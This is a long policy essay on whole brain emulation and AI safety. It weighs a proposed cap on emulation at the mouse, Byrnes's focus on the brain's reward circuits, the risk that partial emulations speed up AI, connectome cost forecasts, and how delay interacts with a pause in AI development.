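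The division resembles one in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI with numerical rewards. In a standard version, the program keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much future reward it can expect from each situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates the error in its estimate,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and adjusts *V* to shrink it. The factor γ, slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. Byrnes complains in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that neuroscientists with a talent for AI mostly study how the brain learns from *r*. He wants to know how the brain calculates *r* in the first place.

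The choice of *r* determines what a learner learns to pursue. The chess program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the signs reversed, the same program would have learned to lose. Byrnes thinks that compassion and other social instincts depend on rewards that steering circuits calculate. If nobody understands those circuits by the time developers build an AI that learns as the cortex does, the developers may not know how to make it compassionate.

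Experiments on mice show how strongly a small steering circuit can affect behavior. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. In 2014 Zheng Wu and colleagues activated one group of neurons in the hypothalamus of these males, and the males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. Parents of both sexes cared for their pups much less after the team destroyed these neurons.

Researchers have studied few steering circuits closely. In a comment on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand of these groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that pace, even 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A connectome would show how the groups connect and help researchers choose which to study first, though it would not reveal what each group does.

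Byrnes expects a connectome to reveal much less about how the cortex learns than about an animal's motives. The strengths of cortical synapses mostly reflect what the animal has already learned, as a trained network's parameters do, and are only indirect evidence of the learning rule that set them. Better maps should therefore advance the study of motives more than the study of intelligence.

It is less clear that today's AI could use the results. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that developers usually train a language model and then adjust its behaviour using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of its answers. A reward function copied from the brain might improve that second step, but nobody has shown that it would. Byrnes designed his plan for AI that learns more like a brain, and in 2023 he expected language models to stop improving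 before they could transform the world. Such a halt looks less likely now that AI agents solve famous problems in mathematics, so his research might arrive too late or suit the wrong kind of system.

### How far a mouse would get him

Chen and Macosko, who build cell atlases and credit Byrnes with inspiring their framework, offer evidence that the two subsystems really differ. Surveys of the whole mouse brain found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more cells. They describe the number of cell types *T* in a region with *N* neurons by a power law,

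*T* = *cN*ᵇ

where *b* is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem. As an illustration, a region ten times as large would have only 1.6 times as many types if *b* were 0.2, but 16 times as many if *b* were 1.2.

If the same pattern holds between species, evolution would have enlarged the human cortex mainly by copying parts that mice already have, but expanded the steering subsystem by adding new parts. Mouse-level work could then reveal much of how human brains learn, but might miss some of the circuits behind human kindness. However, the power law comes from comparing regions within the mouse brain, and the survey of the human hypothalamus described earlier found that most of its neuron types have a close match in mice.

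Byrnes would prefer human data. He worries that innate social drives in humans may be "importantly different even from chimps", in which case an emulated monkey would be a poor substitute too. Mice have some of the relevant drives. Chen and Macosko cite work in rodents that links particular groups of neurons to thirst, nausea and the experience of social isolation. For more complicated emotions, they cite patients who reported despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their hypothalamus or midbrain.

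The mouse cap would still allow most of what Steven Byrnes wants. His first step in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) is to map a human connectome, which the cap permits because it forbids only running the emulation. He also writes there that when he promotes human connectomics for AI safety, he emphasises a route that needs no emulation, because he thinks it is more likely to succeed. A ban on mapping human connectomes would damage his plan far more than the cap would.

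The cap would make theories about human circuits harder to test, because researchers could silence chosen neurons in an emulated person but not in a healthy living one. An emulation of only the human hypothalamus and brainstem might be enough, and it would stay legal because it is neither a whole brain nor a whole cortex. But it would have no cortex to recognise that a friend is in pain, so researchers would have to invent the signals that reach these circuits. This partial emulation might also be a moral loophole, because some scientists, such as Björn Merker, argue that a brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex.

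Even in the mouse, the steering subsystem may be especially hard to emulate. While a mother rat suckles her young, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes to release milk. Byrnes recounts that physiologists needed decades to reproduce this in a model, because the cells coordinate through chemicals released from their dendrites rather than through synapses or electrical junctions. A minimal emulation follows a map of synapses and could leave these signals out. It might reproduce the cortex fairly well but fail in the region that Byrnes cares about most.

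### Seven proposals from neuroscience

The broadest survey of such ideas is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap released by the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience research. It evaluates seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer, only one of which could involve a human emulation.

| Proposal | What it needs | Under the mouse cap |
|---|---|---|
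| Give AI the robustness of animal senses | Recordings from mice, monkeys or people | Legal |
| Build digital twins with virtual bodies | Recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Legal |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Wiring maps and recordings | Legal up to the mouse |
| Design AI that reasons more as people do | Mostly psychology experiments on people | Legal |
| Train AI partly on brain data | Mostly human recordings | Legal |
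| Infer the goals that brains learn to pursue | Wiring, recordings and behaviour from several species | Legal |
| Inspect AI with methods from neuroscience | Mostly the AI systems themselves | Legal |

An experiment in mice already gives the first proposal some support. Image-recognition networks can misidentify objects after changes to a picture that a person would barely notice. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the mouse visual cortex to photographs, then trained a network to treat images as similar partly according to how similarly those neurons responded to them. The training made the network more accurate on noisy pictures and on pictures altered to fool it. The benefit for safety is modest, because recognising pictures correctly does not give an AI good motives.

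Inferring the brain's goals is closest to Byrnes's plan, and two contributors to the roadmap have since turned it into a concrete proposal. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so comparing their wiring might help explain differences in social behaviour. None of these animals is a primate, and the project would only map their brains. Payne has a stake in the idea because he leads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology.

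Wiring alone may not explain the differences. Meadow voles, unlike prairie voles, do not normally form pairs. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add receptors for the hormone vasopressin to the forebrains of male meadow voles, which then preferred to stay near a familiar female. A map that showed every synapse but no receptors would not have shown the cause. Marblestone and Payne plan to label cell types and the major neurotransmitters, which would help. An AI developer would still have to turn the diagram into a reward function.

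### The danger of partial emulations

Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks a complete human emulation would greatly help humanity, but that research towards one is harmful. Along the way, researchers would produce *partial emulations*, by which he means anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers could add such a component to their systems without copying the human values that were supposed to make emulation safe. He therefore considers it "quite bad" to solve anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem.

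He thinks the usual shortcut to emulation makes this worse. Where modellers can't measure how a part of the brain works, they can train an artificial network to replace it. But it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as the human original does. The result might behave like the donor for 30 seconds, then drift away as its artificial learning rules take effect.

Modellers could emulate only the electrical signals of neurons and leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn. That would avoid uncovering the most dangerous knowledge, but Benson-Tilsen thinks an emulation of a person that stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. He also doubts that a project large enough to emulate a human could keep its discoveries secret for years.

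Benson-Tilsen worries that other people could take an emulated mouse's cortex, multiply its size and train it with ordinary machine learning. Stopping emulation at the mouse would not prevent this, since an enlarged mouse cortex does not count as an emulation. One reader objected that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran, but that does not address the enlarged cortex.

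Bostrom has a similar worry about neuromorphic AI. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists the risk that developers will use emulation technology to build less safe kinds of AI.

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects to emulate a human, but he defends mapping. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, mapped a cubic millimetre of it and catalogued the genes active in its cells. The cortex repeats similar circuits throughout, so he thinks a whole-brain map would add little about the cortex that a small laboratory could not already have measured.

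This defence is weaker for a mouse emulation than for a mouse map. Byrnes believes researchers will have to understand how a brain works before they can emulate it. Once that understanding is public, he writes, others could use it to build, for example, a version of the brain with ten times as many cortical neurons and a drive to raise a company's share price in place of its human drives. A working mouse emulation would presumably require much of the same understanding of the cortex, while a map of the mouse's hypothalamus would not.

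### How much neuroscience speeds up AI

Binder tried to measure the hazard in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo that also estimates what an emulated researcher would cost. He asked how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if a funder spent $100 million on emulation. Suppose it is otherwise *T* years away, neuroscience accounts for a share *f* of AI progress, and the world spends *S* dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience. The funder adds a fraction 10⁸/(*ST*) to that spending, so AI arrives sooner by roughly

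*T* × *f* × 10⁸/(*ST*) = *f* × 10⁸/*S* years

The waiting time *T* cancels out. Binder's central estimates, 3% for *f* and 7% for 10⁸/*S*, give 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. His low and high estimates give 0.2 and 4 days.

To get the 7%, he assumes that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation. Elsewhere in the memo he puts a similar category at $2–4 billion, and using that range would roughly halve the 7%. He bases the 3% partly on a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network used to process images, and both date from before 1990. He sees no meaningful influence on 13 others, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

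Recent spending fits his view. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) says that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in transformers. Its contributors want more of the money to go to ideas from the brain, so they have no reason to play down the influence of neuroscience.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but he thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet got very far, and that a team close to emulating a brain would have much more to offer. He names two groups whose funders evidently believe there is something left to find: Flourish, a company with $500 million to search for the brain's "core algorithm", and Astera Neuro, which has similar funding.

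Binder's upper figure of 10% for *f* also allows for a breakthrough. It assumes that neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of an insight that advances AI by five years, for an expected gain of one year per decade. But he gives the emulation project a share of that gain in proportion to its budget, which is reasonable for an average project and too low for a successful one. If a working mouse emulation had even a 5% chance of bringing advanced AI forward by two years, the expected acceleration would be 36 days. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real chance.

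A pause in AI development would also change the result. Binder's 3% reflects years when companies could improve AI by almost any method. If governments stopped them, brain research might become one of the few ways left to make progress. Benson-Tilsen fears this because small groups working on theory are hard to monitor, and research towards emulation would give them new algorithms to try.

### Does a cap keep the danger and lose the benefit?

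Someone deciding whether to lift a cap at the mouse has to compare it with research that continues to humans. One objection to the cap is that laboratories would still learn how a mouse's cortex works, with all the risk that brings, but would stop before reaching the emulated human who was supposed to justify that risk. This objection compares the cap with no emulation research at all.

Let *M* be the safety benefit of mouse work and *H*₁ its harm. Let *H*₂ be the extra harm from partial emulations of primates, *B* the benefit of a human emulation that arrives in time to help, and *p* the probability that one does. The two policies are then worth

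With the cap: *M* − *H*₁

Without it: *M* − *H*₁ − *H*₂ + *pB*

The mouse terms are the same with or without the cap, so the cap is better for AI safety if *H*₂ is greater than *pB*. The danger of mouse research is a reason to avoid it in either case, so it doesn't support going on to primates.

Binder gives a 1% probability to his best case, a pause in which emulations prove useful, and this is a rough upper limit for *p*. If *p* is 1%, the cap is the better policy when the expected harm from partial primate emulations exceeds 1% of the benefit of a timely human emulation. Benson-Tilsen expects emulations of monkeys and chimpanzees to be more useful to AI developers than those of mice, so *H*₂ could easily be that large. The cap would prevent only some of this harm, though, because it permits human wiring maps and models of small pieces of human cortex.

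If many funders supported mouse emulation only as a step towards human emulation, stopping at the mouse would also shrink mouse research, along with its benefits and dangers.

### Which regions to study first

To reduce the danger, Byrnes wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex much later, and he complains that neuroscience is doing the opposite. Developers do not need to know where compassion comes from to build a powerful AI, so research on that question is unlikely to speed them up, and they are unlikely to answer it by accident.

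Benson-Tilsen agrees that this work is probably safe but doubts that it would succeed. He thinks researchers must understand which values would survive if a very intelligent AI examined and rewrote its own goals, as it might. He argues that they can't learn this if they avoid studying how intelligence works. Byrnes replies that parents don't solve this problem before they hand the world to their children, and that a good disposition may be enough. Benson-Tilsen answers that children inherit human values by being human, while engineers would have to create an AI's values from scratch.

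Binder and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about how much delay is worth giving up. Suppose each extra year before advanced AI raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. On Binder's central estimate, a $100 million mapping project would speed up AI enough to lower that chance by about 0.002 points, so even a tiny contribution to alignment would justify it. Benson-Tilsen's example, which he admits may be unfair, is a project that shortens a 30-year pause by two years and raises the chance of solving alignment within ten years by 0.1 points. Losing those two years would lower the chance of a good outcome by two points, 20 times the gain.

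A funder who shared Byrnes's priorities could begin with the mouse's hypothalamus and brainstem, then map the same regions in people. A whole mouse emulation would come late in Byrnes's order, even though a cap at the mouse allows it, because it needs a working model of the cortex and the first two steps don't.

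## Cost estimates and forecasts: when a cap would start to bind

A ban on running primate emulations causes no loss until someone could otherwise run an emulated monkey or person. Forecasts of that date range from the 2030s to the end of the century. They differ mainly over how fast brain maps will get cheaper and how much of the work advanced AI will do.

### The price of a mouse map

Most later cost estimates for a mouse connectome start from *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), by the British medical charity Wellcome. It drew on published evidence and the opinions of leading researchers, and proposed a complete map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates the total cost at $8–22 billion: about $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by software, and $7–21 billion (86–95%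 of the total) for proofreading, in which people correct the software's errors.

Even Wellcome's estimate of about 100,000 person-years of proofreading may be too low. It allows just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, but *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If every neuron took 40 hours, the job would take 1.4 million person-years. Part of the gap is probably because most of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are tiny.

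Two technologies could make proofreading much cheaper. Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, was trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize realistic neuron shapes, so it can reject implausible joins between fragments. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold, which on Wellcome's figures would bring the cost of proofreading down to roughly $90–260 million.

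Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Each cell produces a random combination of marker proteins, which technicians stain in different colours. Eighteen proteins give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. That is fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse brain, so many neurons would share a colour code, but this causes errors only where two neurons with the same code run close together. With 27 proteins, there would be more combinations than neurons.

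In December 2024 Payne predicted a complete mouse map within five years at a hundredth of the earlier cost, or $80–220 million. To do this, E11 Bio would have to map ten times as much tissue each year as the year before, and 100,000 times as much by the end. Payne was looking for partners, so he had a reason to be optimistic. Schons, who relies on the same technologies, first estimates $100 million and about five years, but later in his essay he puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions and further ones in the tens of millions. The higher figure for the first map is more believable, because even if proofreading became cheap, imaging and software would still cost $1.1 billion by Wellcome's estimate.

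### From dollars per neuron to a human map

Zanichelli and colleagues compare mapping projects by their cost per neuron. It fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals, and they project about $1 by 2030. Multiplying these prices by the number of neurons gives a rough cost for each brain:

| Animal | At $100 per neuron | At $10 | At $1 | At 1 cent |
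|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $7 billion | $700 million | $70 million | $700,000 |
| Marmoset | $63 billion | $6.3 billion | $630 million | $6.3 million |
| Rhesus macaque | $640 billion | $64 billion | $6.4 billion | $64 million |
| Human | $8.6 trillion | $860 billion | $86 billion | $860 million |

Zanichelli and colleagues use budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. The mouse map would fit its budget at $10 per neuron and the human map at $1. Schons also considers a $1 billion human map, which would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

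The projection of $1 by 2030 doesn't follow from the past trend. The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 40 years, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, it would take about another 35 years to reach $1, so the projection depends on software replacing most of the proofreaders. The cost also has further to fall for mammals, since Schons estimates that proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron.

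None of these forecasts gives a date for a monkey, but judging by the table, marmosets would come long before humans. A marmoset has nine times as many neurons as a mouse, so if the price per neuron fell by another factor of nine after the first mouse map, the same budget would pay for a marmoset map. The cap would probably start to bind at that point, though the loss would be modest at first because researchers could still experiment on live marmosets.

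### Dates for a working emulation

A map is only part of an emulation. Schons guesses the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both guesses assume someone first succeeds with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish. He thinks this could happen in three to eight years with around $100 million in investment.

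He calls these figures optimistic and his error bars wide. Costs could easily be ten times as high, and a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. A mouse emulation might therefore cost $10 billion and arrive in the 2040s. A human one might cost hundreds of billions and arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The human estimate also assumes that mapping gets much cheaper. At current prices for microscopes and data storage, Schons expects the first human map alone to cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve anyone's personality, and copying a trusted scientist would take longer.

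Schons discussed the subject with more than 50 researchers, and he and his colleagues spent over 3,500 hours on it, but the dates are his own judgement. He did not publish a poll showing how far the researchers agreed. Many of the people he thanks work on brain mapping or emulation, so they may be more hopeful than other neuroscientists.

Other forecasts from 2026 differ even about the mouse. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* says a mouse wiring map will take another 10 to 15 years. It attributes this estimate to unnamed "researchers", and the six McGovern scientists it interviews discuss whether uploading is possible or desirable, not when it might happen. The Decoder reported in March that Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind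 Uploading?* calls that timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". According to Schons, an NIH programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon would need a map of the whole brain and a working model by the same year.

| Forecast | Basis | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | Published evidence and specialists' opinions | Map in 2033–2038 | None given |
| Payne, 2024 | E11 Bio's own plan | Map by the end of 2029 | None given |
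| McGovern Institute, 2026 | Unnamed researchers | Map in 2036–2041 | None given |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Company target | Emulation by early 2028 | Long-term goal, no date |
| Schons, 2026 | Conversations with experts and cost trends | Emulation in the 2030s, perhaps the 2040s | Emulation by the late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |

### If advanced AI does the work

Schons doubts that AI will shorten his timeline much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them handle living or preserved tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. Binder broadly agrees about the years before AGI in his 2026 memo on emulation and AI, which is also the source for the running costs of an emulated person. But he expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. He then asks how long emulation would take if a superintelligent AI designed the experiments, traced the neurons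 and wrote the software, so that only the physical work remained.

The first step, learning the rules by which neurons work, would take 3 to 12 months. A wiring map is a snapshot of the brain at death and does not show how experience changes each synapse. To find out, laboratories would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, fix them chemically at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. Fixing a neuron kills it, so each one yields a single measurement. A batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, however capable the AI is. Nobody knows how many measurements this step needs. Binder estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

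The team would then spend two to four months on tests in mice. They would scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare the emulation's behaviour with a real mouse's. If the emulation failed, they would look for a missing molecule or a wrong rule. The human scan would take another two to four months. Together the three steps would take 7 to 20 months, and Binder thinks the process could easily last more than a year. If a suitable AI arrived at the start of 2035, someone could run a human emulation by late 2036, about a decade before Schons's date.

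The scan is the most expensive step that Binder prices with any confidence. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each and swell them for expansion microscopy. Scanning them all in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, at a total cost of around $4 billion. Finishing in three months would take four times as many microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year. Binder also assumes a design that combines the speed of one existing method with the resolution of another. He estimates that scanning with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion.

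The $4 billion estimate also depends on how many kinds of molecule the scan must record. Current methods label four to six proteins in each imaging pass, and Binder assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of passes. If an accurate model needed 100 proteins, the scan would take 17 to 25 passes and cost $68–100 billion. Schons warns that researchers may need hundreds of labels. AI could help choose which proteins to label, but it can't make every protein in a human brain visible at once.

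### What a temporary cap would preserve

A mouse cap would permit the first two steps of Binder's plan, because neurons in a dish are not a whole brain and the animal tests stop at the mouse. The running ban would also permit the human scan, but a mapping ban would not. Researchers could therefore do much of the preparation before a temporary cap expired.

Some work would remain after the cap ended. Binder suggests that a cautious team might test its methods on monkeys before it risked a human emulation, and those tests could not begin under the cap. Laboratories might also put off expensive work such as scanning a human brain, because a company has little reason to spend billions on a scan if it doesn't know when, or whether, it will be allowed to run the emulation. Cheaper microscopes and better rules for simulating neurons are safer investments, because mouse researchers want them too.

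How long a mouse cap with a fixed expiry date would delay human emulation depends on which forecast is right. Metzinger proposed a moratorium on artificial consciousness that would last until 2050. A mouse cap ending in the same year would delay human emulation by 14 years if advanced AI made it possible in 2036, by two years if it became possible in 2048, and not at all if it became possible in 2070.

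### A cap during a pause in AI development

Delay would matter most if governments had paused AI development and hoped to use emulated people to make AI safer. The pause might collapse before the emulations were ready. Suppose it has a constant monthly rate of collapse *h*, so that the chance it lasts *t* months is e^(−*ht*). If emulations need *T* months and the cap adds *D* months, the cap lowers the chance that they arrive in time by

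*L* = e^(−*hT*) − e^(−*h*(*T* + *D*))

A very stable pause outlasts the delay, and a very fragile one collapses before the emulations would have arrived even without the cap. The loss is greatest in between, at

*h* = ln(1 + *D*/*T*)/*D*

With *T* = 12 and *D* = 12, this gives a monthly rate of 5.8%. The pause then has a 50% chance of lasting one year and a 25% chance of lasting two, so the cap lowers the chance that the pause lasts long enough for emulations by 25 percentage points. That is the largest reduction a one-year delay can cause when emulations need a year. If laboratories have done enough legal preparation to shorten the delay to three months, the largest possible reduction is 8.2 points.

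A permanent cap is different because the emulations never arrive. It removes the whole chance, e^(−*hT*), and does the most damage when the pause is stable:

| Monthly rate of collapse | Chance of success without a cap | Loss from a 3-month delay | Loss from a 12-month delay | Loss from a permanent cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 2.6 points | 10 points | 89 points |
| 5.8% | 50% | 8.0 points | 25 points | 50 points |
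| 15% | 17% | 6.0 points | 14 points | 17 points |

These losses apply only if the pause exists and emulations would help. Binder puts the probability of that at 1%, and he assumes that emulations arriving in time would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On those figures, even the worst one-year delay raises the overall risk by 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000. A permanent cap with a 1% monthly rate of collapse raises it by about one chance in 1,100. Both inputs are guesses, so the comparison between the two caps is more reliable than either risk estimate.

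A short delay also matters less if emulation takes decades. With *T* at 20 years, an extra year of delay lowers the chance that the pause lasts long enough by at most 1.8 points, because it already has to survive two decades. The delay is partly a choice, since a government relying on emulations could lift the cap while the human scan was still under way, which might bring *D* close to zero. The formula's weakest assumption is the constant rate of collapse, because a pause might weaken as computers become cheaper or strengthen as countries learn to enforce it.

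### Would funders pay for the mouse alone?

If a cap discouraged people from funding mouse emulation, it could cause a loss long before anyone could run a primate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect successful emulations of small animals to help justify the large investments that emulating mammals requires. A working mouse emulation could likewise help justify investment in human emulation, and some people may be funding mouse work for that reason.

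The public case for mapping the mouse brain does not depend on emulating a human brain. Wellcome argues that the map would benefit basic neuroscience and medicine. Its *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024), which summarises a grant for work towards a mouse connectome, lists questions such as how brains store memories, how they change in disease and whether they could teach us to build better AI. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) reports that advisers to the director of NIH identified a mouse connectome as a transformative project. Some of those advisers co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement, but it shows that neuroscientists want the map for its own sake. Money given for these reasons could continue under a cap.

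Companies and non-profit groups tend to look further ahead. Payne lists better AI, treatments for brain disorders and detailed simulations of human brain circuits among the possible benefits of E11 Bio's work. A cap would rule out only the largest of those simulations. It would affect Eon more. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's Michael Andregg gives three uses for emulation: understanding and treating the brain, discovering the algorithms behind intelligence, and uploading people. Most of his argument is about uploading, which he hopes will let humans keep up with superintelligence. A permanent cap would leave the first two uses but rule out uploading, which Eon seems to care about most.

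Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer. He is now less certain that it will, given how fast AI is developing, but he thinks emulation could be even more valuable in other ways, such as letting researchers try experiments on a computer before they use animals or patients.

A cap might well drive away people who fund emulation only for AI safety. Benson-Tilsen argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that progress towards emulation does more harm than good until it fully succeeds. A permanent cap would rule out that success, so a funder who accepted his argument should stop paying for mouse emulation altogether, but such a funder would already be wary of it. Binder gives safety funders another reason to hold back. He estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring human emulation forward by only about nine days, because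 advanced AI would redo most of the work. If funders find either argument convincing, a cap would drive away little safety money.

The wiring map is therefore fairly secure, but the rest of a mouse emulation is less so. On Schons's figures, the map accounts for perhaps $100–300 million of the $1 billion total. Most of the remainder would pay for recording living brains, learning to infer function from structure and building the model. Binder puts current spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so losing even a few donors could matter. Suppose spending rose to $100 million a year and 30% of it came from people who wanted human uploads. If they withdrew and nobody replaced them, raising the $1 billion would take about 14 years instead of 10.

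Other funders might replace them. In a TEDxMIT talk quoted by the McGovern Institute, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulation at MIT, said that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions it, while people in Boston tend to look at him with suspicion. A cap would disappoint the people in Silicon Valley but might reassure those in Boston, because a medical charity could support an emulated mouse without appearing to support digital immortality. The charity would also have a scientific reason to support the work, since, according to Jeffrey Brown, another student in Deng's laboratory, anyone who takes emulation seriously has to confront some of the hardest problems in neuroscience.

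A temporary cap would put off fewer investors than a permanent one. Schons forecasts that human emulation is more than 20 years away even if all goes well, so anyone who wants a return within ten years must already earn it from mice, software or microscopes. A cap that expired in 2045 would change little for them, but a permanent one would remove the chance of later selling the company to someone who wanted to emulate people.
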